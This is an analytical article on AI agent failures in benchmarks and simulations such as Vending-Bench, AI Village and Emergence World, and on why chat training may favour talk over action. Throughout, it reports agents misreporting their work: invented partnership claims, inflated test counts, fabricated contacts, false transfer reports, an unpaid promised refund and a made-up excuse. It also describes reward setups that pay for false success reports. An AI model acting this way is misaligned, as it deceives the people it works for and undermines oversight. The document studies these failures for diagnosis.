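Some of the most dramatic transcripts come from agents that had no way to succeed. In a run of Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that it could not make the simulated business work and announced that it would shut down the business and keep the remaining money. The simulation had no way to close the business, so it went on charging $2 a day for the machine's location. The model mistook the charge for theft and reported a cybercrime to the FBI. The simulation was not programmed to send replies from the FBI, and the model's messages grew more desperate, with capital letters and urgent notices of unauthorised charges.

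The trouble began when the model wrote that the business was closed without having closed it. Every new charge then contradicted that record, and the model attributed the charges to an invented crime instead of checking the record. A tool for closing the business, or an automatic notice that it was still open, would probably have changed what followed.

Backlund says that long, crowded inputs made the models of that time break down because AI companies were not yet training for them. One of the podcast's hosts adds that repetition may matter as much as length, since the model saw the same unexplained charge over and over. The harness kept the model's input at a constant size by dropping the oldest part, so running out of memory cannot by itself explain the breakdown. Length and repetition grow together in such a run, so a transcript alone is not enough to separate their effects.

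In Butter-Bench, also from Andon Labs, language models control a robot that resembles a vacuum cleaner as it runs household errands, such as finding the parcel that probably contains butter. In one run, the robot had to return to its dock, but the charger did not work. As the battery drained, the model wrote a status message that included "System has assumed consciousness and chosen chaos", therapy notes for itself, and a musical about its docking problems, with reviews.

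No command could have charged the battery, so the musical did not take the place of one that would have worked. A plain message that the charger was broken would have been useful, and the robot did use Slack to ask people questions in other tasks. Petersson recalls the model as Claude Sonnet 3.5, but he also names that version for the first phase of Project Vend, which Anthropic says used 3.7. Later models reacted similarly but much less strongly when Andon Labs tried to reproduce the scene.

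Gemini 2.5 Pro's crisis in the AI Village lasted longer. The organisation Sage runs the Village, where it gave models from competing companies their own computers, internet access and a shared group chat. Every one to four weeks it set them a new open-ended goal, such as raising money for charity. For most of two weeks Gemini could not list a product for sale because it kept clicking in the wrong place. It concluded that the system was faulty and that it was trapped, and it published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". Sage's staff eventually stepped in to encourage it.

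The original problem was poor skill with a mouse, and the agent's memory made it worse. Gemini had recorded a series of interface errors in its notes and reread them in later sessions, so each new misclick looked like further proof that the system was broken. Sage's team cannot tell whether a fresh copy of the model with empty notes would have developed the same belief, because the Village has only one copy of each model.

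### Other work and invented success

OpenAI's o3 failed differently, regularly dropping the Village's assigned goal to work on spreadsheets. GPT-5 did the same, sometimes for weeks. Like the thank-you e-mails in the invented shop run, this work looks like progress until someone counts only the changes the goal requires. A prompt that only tells such an agent to act more could make it do the spreadsheet work faster.

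Weeks of work on spreadsheets go well beyond preparation, though "organise an event" does not specify the first step and a person might well start with a spreadsheet too. When o3 could not find real data for its spreadsheets, it wrote plausible placeholders and later treated them as real. In one case it referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts for an event. The other agents acted as if the list existed, and each spent more than eight hours searching for it.

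This sort of invention can start as a placeholder, which is reasonable as long as it stays labeled. If a later summary keeps "93 contacts" but drops the label "example data", the next session starts with a false fact that looks like any other entry in the notes.

Claude agents in the Village did more of the assigned work but exaggerated the results. While promoting a screening tool for poverty benefits and a web game, they tried to send about 300 emails. Most contained invented claims about partnerships with charities or how many people had adopted the game. Only dozens arrived, because the rest went to addresses that did not exist. Claude Opus 4 also claimed to have completed more than 50 benchmark tests when it had done only a fraction.

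Sage's team searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for signs of deliberate deception. In 64 cases, or about one summary in 1,700, an agent expressed the intention to make something up and then did so, for example by reporting a fake web address or an action it had never taken. The agents also made false claims without expressing any such intention, so this rate does not measure how often they made false claims overall. A developer who searches an agent's reasoning for plans to deceive would miss the claims made without a stated intention.

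### What faded in later models

By the end of 2025, according to the AI Village team, several of these habits had disappeared. Unlike o3, GPT-5.2 had not abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets, or invented a phone or a budget. Gemini 3 Pro continued through setbacks without expressing distress. Claude Opus 4.5 worked about twice as fast as Claude Sonnet 3.7, with 15 chess matches to Sonnet's 8 and 18 museum exhibits to Sonnet's 8. But the agents still made some things up, and during the chess tournament Gemini 3 Pro seemed to believe that a human was operating its computer and was slowing down for lack of coffee.

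The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the later models worked under different conditions, because over the same nine months Sage closed the group chat to outsiders, lengthened the working day, added agents and rewrote some of the guidance. Second, there was only one copy of each model. If a model falls into despair in one run out of three, a single run will still show no despair two times out of three. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 10%, a developer would need 29 independent runs with no cases, because 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047.

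One published plea for help is enough to show that a model in that setting can write one, although it does not show how often this happens or why. Sage's team therefore calls its results existence proofs, not measurements. The claim that open despair has faded has somewhat more support than a single pair of runs would give it, because Andon Labs saw the same change when it repeated the broken-charger test with later models.

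Models from 2026 break promises less dramatically. In runs of Vending-Bench with Claude Opus 4.6, a simulated customer asked for a refund on a faulty product, and the model wrote that it would pay but never did. The founders told Latent Space that, in its reasoning, the model had weighed a $3.50 refund against the effort and decided that every dollar mattered. Without that reasoning, the missing payment would look like any other stalled action.

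The same log entry can therefore come from an agent that has stalled because it lost track of its task or from one that, like this one, is pursuing profit too hard. Andon Labs has run about ten simulations per model, and Petersson says that lying and price-fixing appear repeatedly in Anthropic's recent models and almost never in those of OpenAI and Google. The behaviour stopped when Andon Labs told models that only their ethics would count, and they became more aggressive when told to care only about profit. A developer who fixes stalling by demanding results more forcefully should check that the agent still keeps its promises.

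Luna, an agent that runs a real store for Andon Labs, is a milder example. It stopped using its scheduling tools, kept the schedule in its own text files and lost track of it. When someone asked whether the store was open, Luna replied that it had decided to close at weekends so the team could rest. But the scheduling tools showed that it had assigned staff to work that weekend. Backlund thinks it made up the explanation afterwards to cover the mistake.

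### Ten agents that died

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days and repeated this with different models. The agents had professions such as scientist, explorer or conflict mediator, and they could use more than 120 tools in more than 40 places. They had to stay active to survive, because their energy fell constantly and they died when it reached zero. To recharge, an agent had to be at home and have credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by presenting achievements at regular contests, where the other agents voted on the winners.

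The system prompt clearly told the agents to act. It instructed them to communicate only through tool calls and warned that nobody would see any other text. A section headed "BIAS TOWARD ACTION" said that empty talk costs energy and influence. The results below are for the four worlds in which all ten agents ran on the same model. The crime figures come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own summary.

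| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Public posts | Standard tools used by at least three agents | Buildings visited by at least three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 249 | 72.6% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 281 | 76.9% | 94.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 18 | 56.4% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 12 | 21.4% | 23.5% |

The Grok agents fought, stole and burned buildings, and their world ended after about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed hardly any crimes. According to Emergence AI, they failed to take the actions they needed to survive, and all died within seven days.

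The ten GPT-5-mini agents wrote the fewest public posts, cast no votes on the town's proposals and declared almost no relationships with each other. These figures don't suggest that they spent their time chatting until their energy ran out, and Akkil and colleagues describe them as agents that act but do not coordinate. They may still have talked privately. Agents could speak only through tools, which included ones for addressing a neighbour, sending a message and thinking aloud, the last of which has no effect on the town. None of the study's eleven indicators measures how often agents used these tools.

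The agents may also have failed to find what they needed. At least three of them used only about 25 of the 117 standard tools, and they visited fewer than a quarter of the buildings together. Many tools appeared only in a particular building or after the agent's reasoning had touched on the subject. The prompt's line about energy warned of death at zero but named no tool for restoring it, whereas the line about self-care named the right function. (An additional emergency notice appeared when a need became critical.)

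The GPT-5-mini agents' early deaths explain some of their low figures, since they had less time to explore. They don't explain all of them, because the Grok agents had even less time and still reached more than half of the tools. The survival tools could be found, as all twenty Claude and Gemini agents stayed alive with the same prompt and catalogue. This doesn't show whether the GPT-5-mini agents looked for the tools and missed them or never looked. The economy may also have contributed, because an agent needed its neighbours' votes to earn credits. Ten agents that ignored each other could therefore all run out of money, even if each behaved sensibly.

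Akkil and colleagues have released their tool-call logs, which could settle much of the question of why the agents died. Rejected attempts to recharge would suggest that agents lacked credits or were in the wrong place. Long series of speech calls would support the view that they talked instead of recharging. If the logs contain neither, the agents probably never tried to survive. The study's label, "dysfunction without governance", does not help because its definition requires an intact population, and every agent in this world had died.

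The Gemini world is a better example of talk that didn't match the facts. Its agents talked a great deal and built elaborate shared stories that the town's records didn't support, yet all ten survived. Talking a lot and failing to act are therefore separate problems, even in a town designed to punish empty talk. When Akkil and colleagues checked agents' messages against the records, they also found that one agent's transfer of a credit had failed, and two seconds later the agent reported that it had sent the credit.

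In a fifth world, which mixed four models, the town hall marked a proposal to create a new agent as implemented, but the agent never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for its arrival and published a welcome letter. Akkil and colleagues list the nonexistent agent among the cases of misinformation. This seems harsh, because the agents were relying on the environment's official record. A developer should check the tool outputs before blaming a model for a story like this.

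Emergence AI ran each configuration several times and reports that its overall outcome was the same each time, although it published figures from only one run of each. The deaths in the GPT-5-mini world are therefore unlikely to have been a chance result of one run. But the repeated runs cannot show what caused the deaths, because they all used the same tools, prompt and economy.

### Runs without an assigned task

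In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 agents alone on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with no assigned task to abandon. The agents, called Eko, ran on Claude Opus 4.7 in an ordinary coding assistant. They could move, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. A program started each session with "Begin" and told the model to continue whenever it stopped. Every hour, the program cleared the conversation and reset the island but kept the agent's notes.

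The agents climbed hills, stacked blocks, laid out star constellations and tried to bowl with a rock. One threw a ring into the ocean and built a heart in its memory. The same agent later wrote that it was resting on the edge of a galaxy it had built. When prompted to continue, it replied several times with a single dot. Text-only turns like these would be a sign of trouble in an agent running a shop, but they were harmless on the island because the agent had no work to neglect.

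A file in each agent's workspace described Eko as curious, easily bored and keen to explore and learn. The 13 main runs cannot show whether this persona led the agents to act as they did without a task, because every run had both the file and a program that would not let the agent stop. To test how much the description mattered, Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without the file and with a shorter system prompt. Eunice Yu, a cognitive scientist quoted in UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks*, says their paper does not establish that the agents' activity was play.

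On the island, the agents' reports were mostly true where the researchers could check them. Eight agents recorded climbing the highest point, and their positions confirm it. Twelve of the thirteen agents recorded a technique that combines jumping and moving, and the one that didn't never reached a raised platform. The agents' notes were also useful. Agents with 30 hours of experience generally beat newcomers on later building and climbing tests, and deleting the notes on a technique harmed performance on the test that needed it.

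Other agents do much less when nobody tells them what to do. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten mostly small or older models the files of a public office, such as a hospital planning its wards. The files contained problems that an attentive employee could have found and fixed. Under open prompts such as "Do what you want.", the agent reached the turn or time limit without writing a file in 80.3% of runs. Only 18.7% produced a document or a task of the agent's own. When the prompt explicitly asked for a short summary, 86.0% of runs produced something.

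The idle agents spent most of their turns reading, and 27.3% of all turns in the study were spent rereading files. Reflection made up 6.2% of turns and social talk less than 0.1%, partly because the harness required an action in every turn and gave the agents nobody to talk to. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent noted that it needed an instruction, as a chat assistant might while waiting for its user.

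*OpenLife* (2026) describes something similar in agents with access to the open internet, which mostly reacted to messages and started little on their own. The researchers attribute this both to the agents' weak mechanisms for sustained work and to an environment with almost no way to earn money. They also removed instructions that had discouraged autonomy, so the agents' early passivity came partly from following their prompts.

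Eko had a newer model than the reading agents, a livelier world, notes that survived each reset and a description that encouraged curiosity, so comparing them cannot establish what keeps an agent active. In their own experiment, Kozachek and Srivastava changed only the instruction and kept the files the same. They tried a request that a busy manager might make: "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Across the nine models they could compare directly, 19% of runs produced something, compared with 17% under the open prompts. The tenth model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, replaced an older model. It worked on at least one of the hidden problems in 87% of its runs, and in 35% it wrote a file that contradicted the records.

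## How training for conversation can favour talk over action

Some of the idle agents in Kozachek and Srivastava's study behaved like chat assistants waiting for a user. Developers deliberately train models to act like chat assistants. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to respond conversationally and warmly, according to its *The persona selection model*. The same training may make agents talk when they should act.

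Training for conversation could plausibly favour talk over action in three ways. The example dialogues may teach a model to answer and then wait. The rewards may depend on how a reply reads instead of what the agent did. Or the model may be continuing a character who mostly talks. The evidence for all three is indirect, and weak models, awkward tools, long reasoning and caution can produce similar logs.

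### Answering and then waiting

In examples of ordinary conversation, the assistant nearly always replies with text alone and then waits for the user. An agent should do this only when its work is done.

Even a small leftover tendency to chat can stop a model from finishing a long task. Suppose the model has a probability p of producing a text-only turn at each step, and the harness ends the run when this happens. The probability of getting through n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 2% and n = 50, this is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so nearly two runs out of three would stop early.

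| Risk of a text-only turn at each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

To finish 50 steps in 90% of runs, the model could produce a text-only turn only about once in 475 steps. A harness that sends reminders can achieve nearly the same result without retraining. If 2% of steps are text-only and a reminder gets the agent working again in 90% of those cases, only 0.2% of steps end the run, and about 90% of runs reach step 50.

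The formula assumes that every turn in every run carries the same risk, which is unlikely. If half the runs had a 4% risk per turn and the other half had none, the average would still be 2%, but about 56% of runs would survive. A developer therefore can't calculate the survival rate from the average alone. The table also shows that longer tasks fail more often even if the risk per turn never changes. To show that an agent loses track of its task over time, a developer would need to find a rising risk per turn.

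Qwen3.7-max and some OpenAI coding models have stopped early, which fits this explanation but doesn't show that conversational training is the cause. A direct test would be to tune one copy of a base model on conversations and another on records of tool use, then count each copy's text-only turns in the same harness.

*AgentBench* (2023), an early test of 27 models in eight environments, allows a partial comparison of two kinds of chat tuning. Vicuna-13b and Llama-2-13b-chat share a base model, but Vicuna was tuned on conversations that users had held with OpenAI's models and then shared. Vicuna's overall score was 0.93, compared with 0.77 for the Llama model, and it did better in five of the eight environments, so learning from users' chats did not make it the worse agent overall.

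This is weak evidence about chat tuning in general, because both models had it. Both were also poor agents. Vicuna completed 10.4% of the command-line tasks and Llama 4.2%, while in a card game Vicuna scored 0.1 and Llama 26.4. *AgentBench* attributes Vicuna's lead to the quality of its training data. If that is right, the content of the training conversations may matter more than their conversational format.

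### Rewarding the account of the work

The second possible cause is the reward. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) write the reward model's score as r(x, y), where x is the query and y is the reply. Training makes replies that score above a baseline more likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its original version. In an environment such as a game, the reward is instead R(s, a), which depends on the environment's state, s, and the action, a.

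The state of the world is not an input to the score r(x, y), so two agents that send the shop's owner the same report get the same score, even if only one of them ordered the cola.

In an invented example, a reward model gives 0.9 to a report that a cola is on its way and 0.4 to an honest report that the order failed. An agent that tries to order succeeds 80% of the time and reports the result truthfully, so its average reward is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. An agent that always reports success without ordering gets 0.90. Training on this reward would favour the second agent, although nobody intended to reward lying.

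This explanation predicts false reports of success more strongly than it predicts early stopping. It fits the file-review tests by Smyth and colleagues, in which recent models often claimed to have fully reviewed files they had not opened. But those tests did not compare models trained with different rewards, so they don't show that training caused the claims. The prediction should weaken as developers reward agents for results that a program can check.

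Giving the grader more information may not be enough. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested a language model as a judge, and it accepted most of the unsupported claims even though it could check the agents' logs. If such a model supplied the reward, an agent could still earn it with a convincing account of work it had not done.

### Continuing a character

The third explanation builds on the idea that a model continues whatever character the text so far describes. Shanahan and colleagues compare a dialogue agent to a performer in improvised theatre. The model can draw on novels, screenplays and interviews to continue many kinds of scene.

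Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a game in which the model "thinks of" an object and the user asks yes-or-no questions. The model can answer these without settling on an object at the start. When the user gives up, it names something that fits all its earlier replies. If the user regenerates that answer, the model may name a different object that also fits. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the model treats its role in the same way. At any point, several characters fit the conversation so far, and each new sentence rules some out.

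An agent's next step therefore depends on the style of its trajectory as well as its instructions. After a record full of commands and results, the model is likely to write another command, but after one that reads like a scene between two shopkeepers, it is more likely to write dialogue. The model may also learn from fiction that describing an action is enough to make it happen. If it continues the trajectory as a story, it could write "She sent the order" and move on to the next scene without sending the order.

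However, role-play can also involve action. Shanahan and colleagues warn that a model with access to e-mail or a bank account can have real effects while playing a part. The Claude model that reported an imaginary cybercrime to the FBI did so by calling its e-mail tool. The role-play account can therefore explain both an agent that talks and one that acts, depending on the character, so it is hard to test with a single transcript.

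Shanahan and colleagues suggest a useful check, which is to sample the same turn many times. If the model is making something up, its answers will vary widely. If it has learned a falsehood, or is playing someone who sincerely believes one, the answers will be much more alike. A developer could test an invented reply from a wholesaler this way by seeing whether the delivery day changes. The check is less useful for a narrated order, because the quantity and address are already in the trajectory and would stay the same in every sample.

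Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models and left open how far their account applies after reinforcement learning. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an answer for chat-tuned models, proposing that tuning selects and refines the Assistant from among the many characters the model learned to simulate in pre-training. On this view, to predict what a training example will teach, a developer should ask what sort of character would give that reply to that prompt.

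Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests also began to express a wish to harm people, although the training examples contained only code. The same examples did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. This makes sense if the model learns about a character as well as a task, since writing insecure code on request is not a sign of malice.

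Marks and colleagues also cite a report that OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, although it had no such tool. It described mistakes it had supposedly made while copying a number from the screen. Many people who answer programming questions run code on their own laptops, so a character based on them might too. The training text is therefore a plausible source of this narrated action.

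Under the persona selection model, rewarding a behaviour can also change the character a model plays. Marks and colleagues predict that training a model to deny knowing its system prompt, when it knows the prompt but may not reveal it, would make that character more willing to lie. By the same reasoning, rewarding false reports about orders could make a model more willing to lie in tasks other than shopkeeping. Examples in which the Assistant only gives advice might similarly teach the model to play an adviser, who tells other people what to do. This extends their argument to agents, and the experiments with insecure code do not test it.

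Some of the supporting evidence comes from research that found chat-tuned models reuse internal features from pre-training to represent the Assistant, including an "Assistant Axis" that also exists in the corresponding base models. Marks and colleagues point out that reused features may be easier to find and interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

Their theory also has trouble with some odd behaviour. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no, then corrected itself in the same reply. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray the Assistant and did it badly. This may be true, but a theory that attributes its exceptions to poor acting is hard to refute. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. They expect other causes to matter more as later training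 increases, although they did not find the theory less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially.

Some agents may loop because they copy their past actions, a simpler explanation than role-play. Schmied and colleagues gave Google's Gemma2 models records of a game in which a player had pressed one button again and again. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when it gave poor rewards, while the 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time. An agent that announces the same step over and over, as o3-mini did in Vending-Bench, might likewise be copying its own earlier messages.

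### Knowing the right action and taking another

The best-known measurement of the gap between a model's words and its actions comes from the same game. Each button had its own unknown average payout, and the player had 50 turns to earn as much as possible. Schmied and colleagues asked the 27-billion-parameter model to use a standard method called upper confidence bound (UCB). The method scores each button by adding its average payout so far to a bonus that is larger for buttons the player has rarely tried. The player then presses the button with the highest score.

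Over 64 games, the model's written calculation identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of them, it pressed the best button it had tried so far, ignoring the bonus it had just calculated.

A correct statement about what to do next is therefore poor evidence that the model will do it, at least for a mid-sized model in this game. But the model calculated, pressed a button and collected the payout turn after turn, so it was not talking instead of acting. The game also could not stall, because the program pressed a random button whenever the model's output contained no valid action. Schmied and colleagues attribute the errors to a strong preference for options that have already paid well. They did not compare models with and without chat tuning, and they describe their models as small to medium-sized.

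If talk simply replaced action, chat-tuned agents should say more than human experts and use fewer tools. In *The Behavior Gap*, Baidya, Das and Gao (2025) compared three models with human experts in customer service, using two sets of booking conversations and one set of real support calls. They gave each model a human conversation up to a certain point and compared its next turn with what the expert had done.

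The models used more dialogue acts (things an utterance does, such as informing, asking or apologising) per turn than the experts. They also made more tool calls, which is the opposite of what we would expect if talk crowded out action, but many of those tool calls were the wrong ones. On the support calls, the GPT-4o agent had an F1 score of 0.464 for dialogue acts and 0.139 for tools, where 1 is a perfect match with the expert.

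The models' excess of tool calls over the experts' may be smaller than it looks. Baidya and colleagues had no log of the experts' tool use, so they used a language model to infer it from the transcripts, and it could have missed look-ups the experts didn't mention. Every model also continued a conversation that a person had kept on track. No agent had to continue from ten turns of its own chatter, so the study can't rule out that talk displaces action later in a run.

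Telling the agent which tools the expert had used raised its ratings on the support calls by 26.3% on average. But these ratings share a weakness with rewards based on text. GPT-4o gave them after reading only the conversation and the reply, so a reply that falsely claimed to have transferred the customer to another department could have scored well.

### Weak models and awkward tools

A developer should check whether the model can do the task before blaming chat tuning. *AgentBench* recorded how each run ended, and its results for four environments show that the outcome depended heavily on the task.

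| Environment | Ended normally | Broke the required format | Chose an unavailable action | Ran out of turns or repeated itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 37.9% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| Household tasks in a text game | 13.1% | 0.0% | 64.1% | 22.1% |
| Questions about a large knowledge base | 30.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 67.9% |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.5% |

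The few remaining runs exceeded the model's input limit. Ending normally does not mean that the agent succeeded.

These categories come from 2023 and don't separate talk from other failures. A chatty reply to the database program and a real query with a small formatting mistake would both count as format errors. The last column combines agents that worked too slowly with agents that repeated themselves. In the puzzles, asking the host questions is the only way to act, so an agent could use up all its turns without making any idle remarks.

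The format errors were most common in the database environment, where the program checked the format strictly and allowed no second attempt. *AgentBench* suggests that some models used similar formats from their training instead. An agent can therefore produce text that the harness can't execute even when it is trying to act.

In *WorldBench* (2026), a test of agents in several languages, the strongest models' failed runs most often ended with a wrong result, while the smallest models' most often hit the limit on steps. EuroLLM-9B had the highest share of failures from hitting the limit, at 43%. Weaker models also produced more malformed actions and were less likely to finish cleanly. This strong relation with ability would be surprising if chat tuning alone caused agents to stall.

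The interface can make a large difference even with a capable model. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, tested OpenAI's o1 on real software problems with two interfaces. When o1 had to write its actions as text in a format explained in the prompt, it solved 29.1% of the problems. When it used native function calling, the structured format for tool calls that the model supports directly, it solved 47.7%. Its score for relying on its own reasoning instead of the environment also fell, from 2.43 to 1.05 on a scale of 0 to 10.

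A developer who saw only the first version might have concluded that o1 was reluctant to act. But Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the format explains the whole improvement, because it raised o1's score only from 36% to 41% on a separate test of multi-turn tool use. The effect of the interface is also hard to separate from the effect of training, since models that support function calling have usually been trained to make the calls.

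### Planning instead of trying

Cuadron and colleagues designed their scale to measure "overthinking", which they define as relying too much on internal reasoning and too little on feedback from the environment. They looked for three patterns in 3,908 trajectories from 19 models:

- the agent keeps planning and makes little progress;
- it issues a series of dependent actions at once, without waiting to see if the first one worked;
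- it ends the task because it has predicted the result instead of checking it.

Only the first and last resemble talking instead of acting. The second is almost the reverse, since the agent acts too much before it looks. A developer therefore can't tell from a high score which problem an agent has.

Models trained for long reasoning scored 3.5 on average for overthinking, and the others scored 2.2. In both groups, models with higher scores solved fewer problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned the scores without being told whether the agent had succeeded, and its scores agreed well with those of four human experts on a sample of 20 trajectories. The correlation doesn't prove that overthinking caused the failures, because a weak model may both plan badly and solve few problems.

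In two families of models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the smaller versions generally scored higher. Cuadron and colleagues suspect that small models understand the environment poorly and fall back on their own reasoning after repeated failures. The family trained to reason averaged 6.7 and the ordinary one 5.0, so reasoning training may add to the problem without being its only source.

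However, more reasoning did not always mean less action. At low effort, which gives it fewer tokens for reasoning, o1 had a slightly higher overthinking score than at high effort (2.77 compared with 2.43). DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained for reasoning. Simply cutting an agent's reasoning time could therefore leave it less prepared without making it act more.

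### Stopping to ask permission

An agent may reply with only text out of caution rather than conversational habit, such as when it asks for approval before a payment or a cancellation. The two causes should differ in where the agent stops. A cautious agent would look up the stock and the balance without asking, then pause before spending money. An agent with a general habit of handing the turn back to the user would also stop after harmless look-ups.

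The wording also helps distinguish a request for permission, such as "Shall I order two cases for $28?", from a promise of action that needs no further reply, such as "I'm ordering two cases now." An agent that asks for approval its instructions have already given is being too cautious, but it is still telling the truth about what it has done.

### Agents that tell users too little

An agent can also talk too little. Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Makes LLM Agents Introverted*, tested seven models in simulated customer service, where the agent has to work with both a user and tools. In one set-up, the agent had to call a "think" function before every reply or other tool call. The user could not see these thoughts.

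Forced thinking often made the results worse. In the airline tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 50% to 42%, GPT-4.1's from 58% to 52% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 58% to 20%. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved by about 4 points. With only 50 airline tasks, an 8-point change is four tasks and could easily be chance, but Gemini's 38-point fall is much too large for that.

Li and colleagues also split the agents' replies into single statements and counted those that told the user about the current situation or the available options. The count fell for nearly all models when they had to think first. In one case, a customer wanted to return several items and cancel a garden hose from a newer order, but the shop could cancel only the whole order. The agent without forced thinking explained this, and the customer decided to keep the order. The agent with forced thinking asked for confirmation without mentioning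 the restriction, so the customer agreed to a cancellation that should not have happened.

Both agents stopped to ask before they acted. What mattered was whether the question contained the fact that the customer needed to answer it.

Lost information probably does not explain all of the decline, because fewer long replies did not consistently go with worse results. Gemini had the largest fall in the airline tasks, but its average number of long replies per task barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.34, and the difference could be due to chance. DeepSeek's average fell from 1.24 to 0.40, yet its airline result improved. Length is a crude measure of information, though, since one short sentence would have been enough in the case of the hose.

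Li and colleagues then added an instruction to share relevant information with the user, which raised success rates in three models by 0 to 4 points. The gains were modest and the sets of tasks were small. The agents in this test also weren't told to think first, so the result doesn't show that the instruction would undo the harm from forced thinking.

Calls to the "think" function can also raise the share of an agent's turns that include a tool call, even as the agent tells the customer less and completes fewer tasks. The thank-you e-mails raised this share in the invented shop run.

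## What persona instructions do to an agent's work

If a model continues whatever character its text describes, changing the character in its instructions should change its work. One way to test this is to give a model the same tasks with and without a persona. Several groups have done this since 2025, but they were looking for bias, lost accuracy or broken rules, not for agents that talk instead of acting.

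### Identities that have nothing to do with the task

*From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (Cao, Sun and Yue, 2025) gave agents 23 identities, such as "Buddhist" or "farmer", that should have made no difference to their work. The identities covered gender, race or origin, religion and profession. Three models took five tests: a card game, household tasks in a text game called ALFWorld, command-line tasks, database queries, and online shopping in a simulation called WebShop. The table gives each model's score without a persona, then its lowest and highest scores with the six identities based on race or origin.

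| Test | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 78.2 (59.1 to 70.9) | 71.2 (45.0 to 77.0) | 61.7 (37.9 to 57.9) |
| Household tasks | 52.0 (46.0 to 56.0) | 86.0 (86.0 to 92.0) | 72.0 (70.0 to 76.0) |
| Command line | 34.0 (31.9 to 38.2) | 31.9 (31.9 to 38.2) | 45.8 (43.1 to 49.3) |
| Database queries | 50.7 (48.0 to 51.3) | 33.7 (32.7 to 33.7) | 55.7 (54.3 to 56.7) |
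| Online shopping | 58.2 (57.2 to 58.9) | 57.0 (56.7 to 58.5) | 60.6 (60.2 to 63.6) |

The largest drop was 26.2 points, in the card game, when DeepSeek-V3 was given the identity of someone from Africa. Shopping scores barely changed. In the household tasks, DeepSeek-V3 did at least as well with each of the six identities as with no identity.

Cao and colleagues conclude that irrelevant identities distort an agent's decisions. However, their persona runs began with a user message assigning the identity and a ready-made assistant reply that agreed, offered to help and invited a question. The baseline runs had neither message. The reply is an ordinary chatbot greeting that doesn't sound like a farmer or a Buddhist, and it puts a text-only turn at the start of the record the model continues. The greeting alone might therefore have changed how the agent worked.

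The card game results partly fit this explanation. Of the 18 scores behind the first row of the table, 17 are below the baseline, and the average drop is similar in all three models (11, 12 and 14 points). A shared cause such as the greeting could produce this pattern. Separating the two causes would have required a third condition with the same two messages but no identity.

The greeting can't explain differences between identities, because every persona run had it. DeepSeek-V3 scored 45.0 in the card game as someone from Africa and 77.0 as a white person. But chance could account for much of such differences. The household scores move in steps of two points, which suggests there were 50 tasks. GPT-4o-mini scored about 52% on them without a persona, 56% as a woman and 46% as a man. The drop from 52% to 46% would be only three tasks, though Cao and colleagues link it to stereotypes about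 men and housework.

The card game test may be even smaller. The command-line and database scores are consistent with the 144 and 300 tasks in *AgentBench*, whose card game test has only 20 games. If Cao and colleagues used that set, the standard error of a difference between two win rates would be about 15 points, so even the largest drop would be less than two standard errors. That drop also comes from the most extreme of 345 persona scores. The standard error may be smaller than 15 points, because the card game score doesn't seem to be a simple count of wins.

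The scores don't look like the result of a general tendency to talk, which should do more damage in longer tasks. *AgentBench* estimates that a household task takes 35 turns, a card game 30, and a shopping task or database query 5. If a persona added a 0.5% risk of a text-only turn at each step, and such a turn ended the run, it would stop about 16% of the 35-turn runs but only 2.5% of the 5-turn runs. The household tasks should therefore have suffered at least as much as the card game, but they didn't. It's still possible that the persona made the agent talk only in the card game.

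### Expert roles

An identity such as "Buddhist" gives an agent nothing to use in a card game. A relevant job title might be more useful, because a word like "cardiologist" calls up standards, procedures and what to check first. This is the usual reason for telling a model it is an expert.

Results with this technique have been mixed. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) cites earlier research that found better reasoning with expert roles and other research that found no reliable benefit across 162 roles. In the paper's own tests, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest expert description and to 66.3% with the longest. On open-ended questions graded by a language model, expert personas improved results in five of eight categories, including writing and extracting information from a text, but worsened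 them in coding, mathematics and the humanities. In one example, Mistral-7B correctly calculated the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but with a mathematics persona it miscounted the outcomes.

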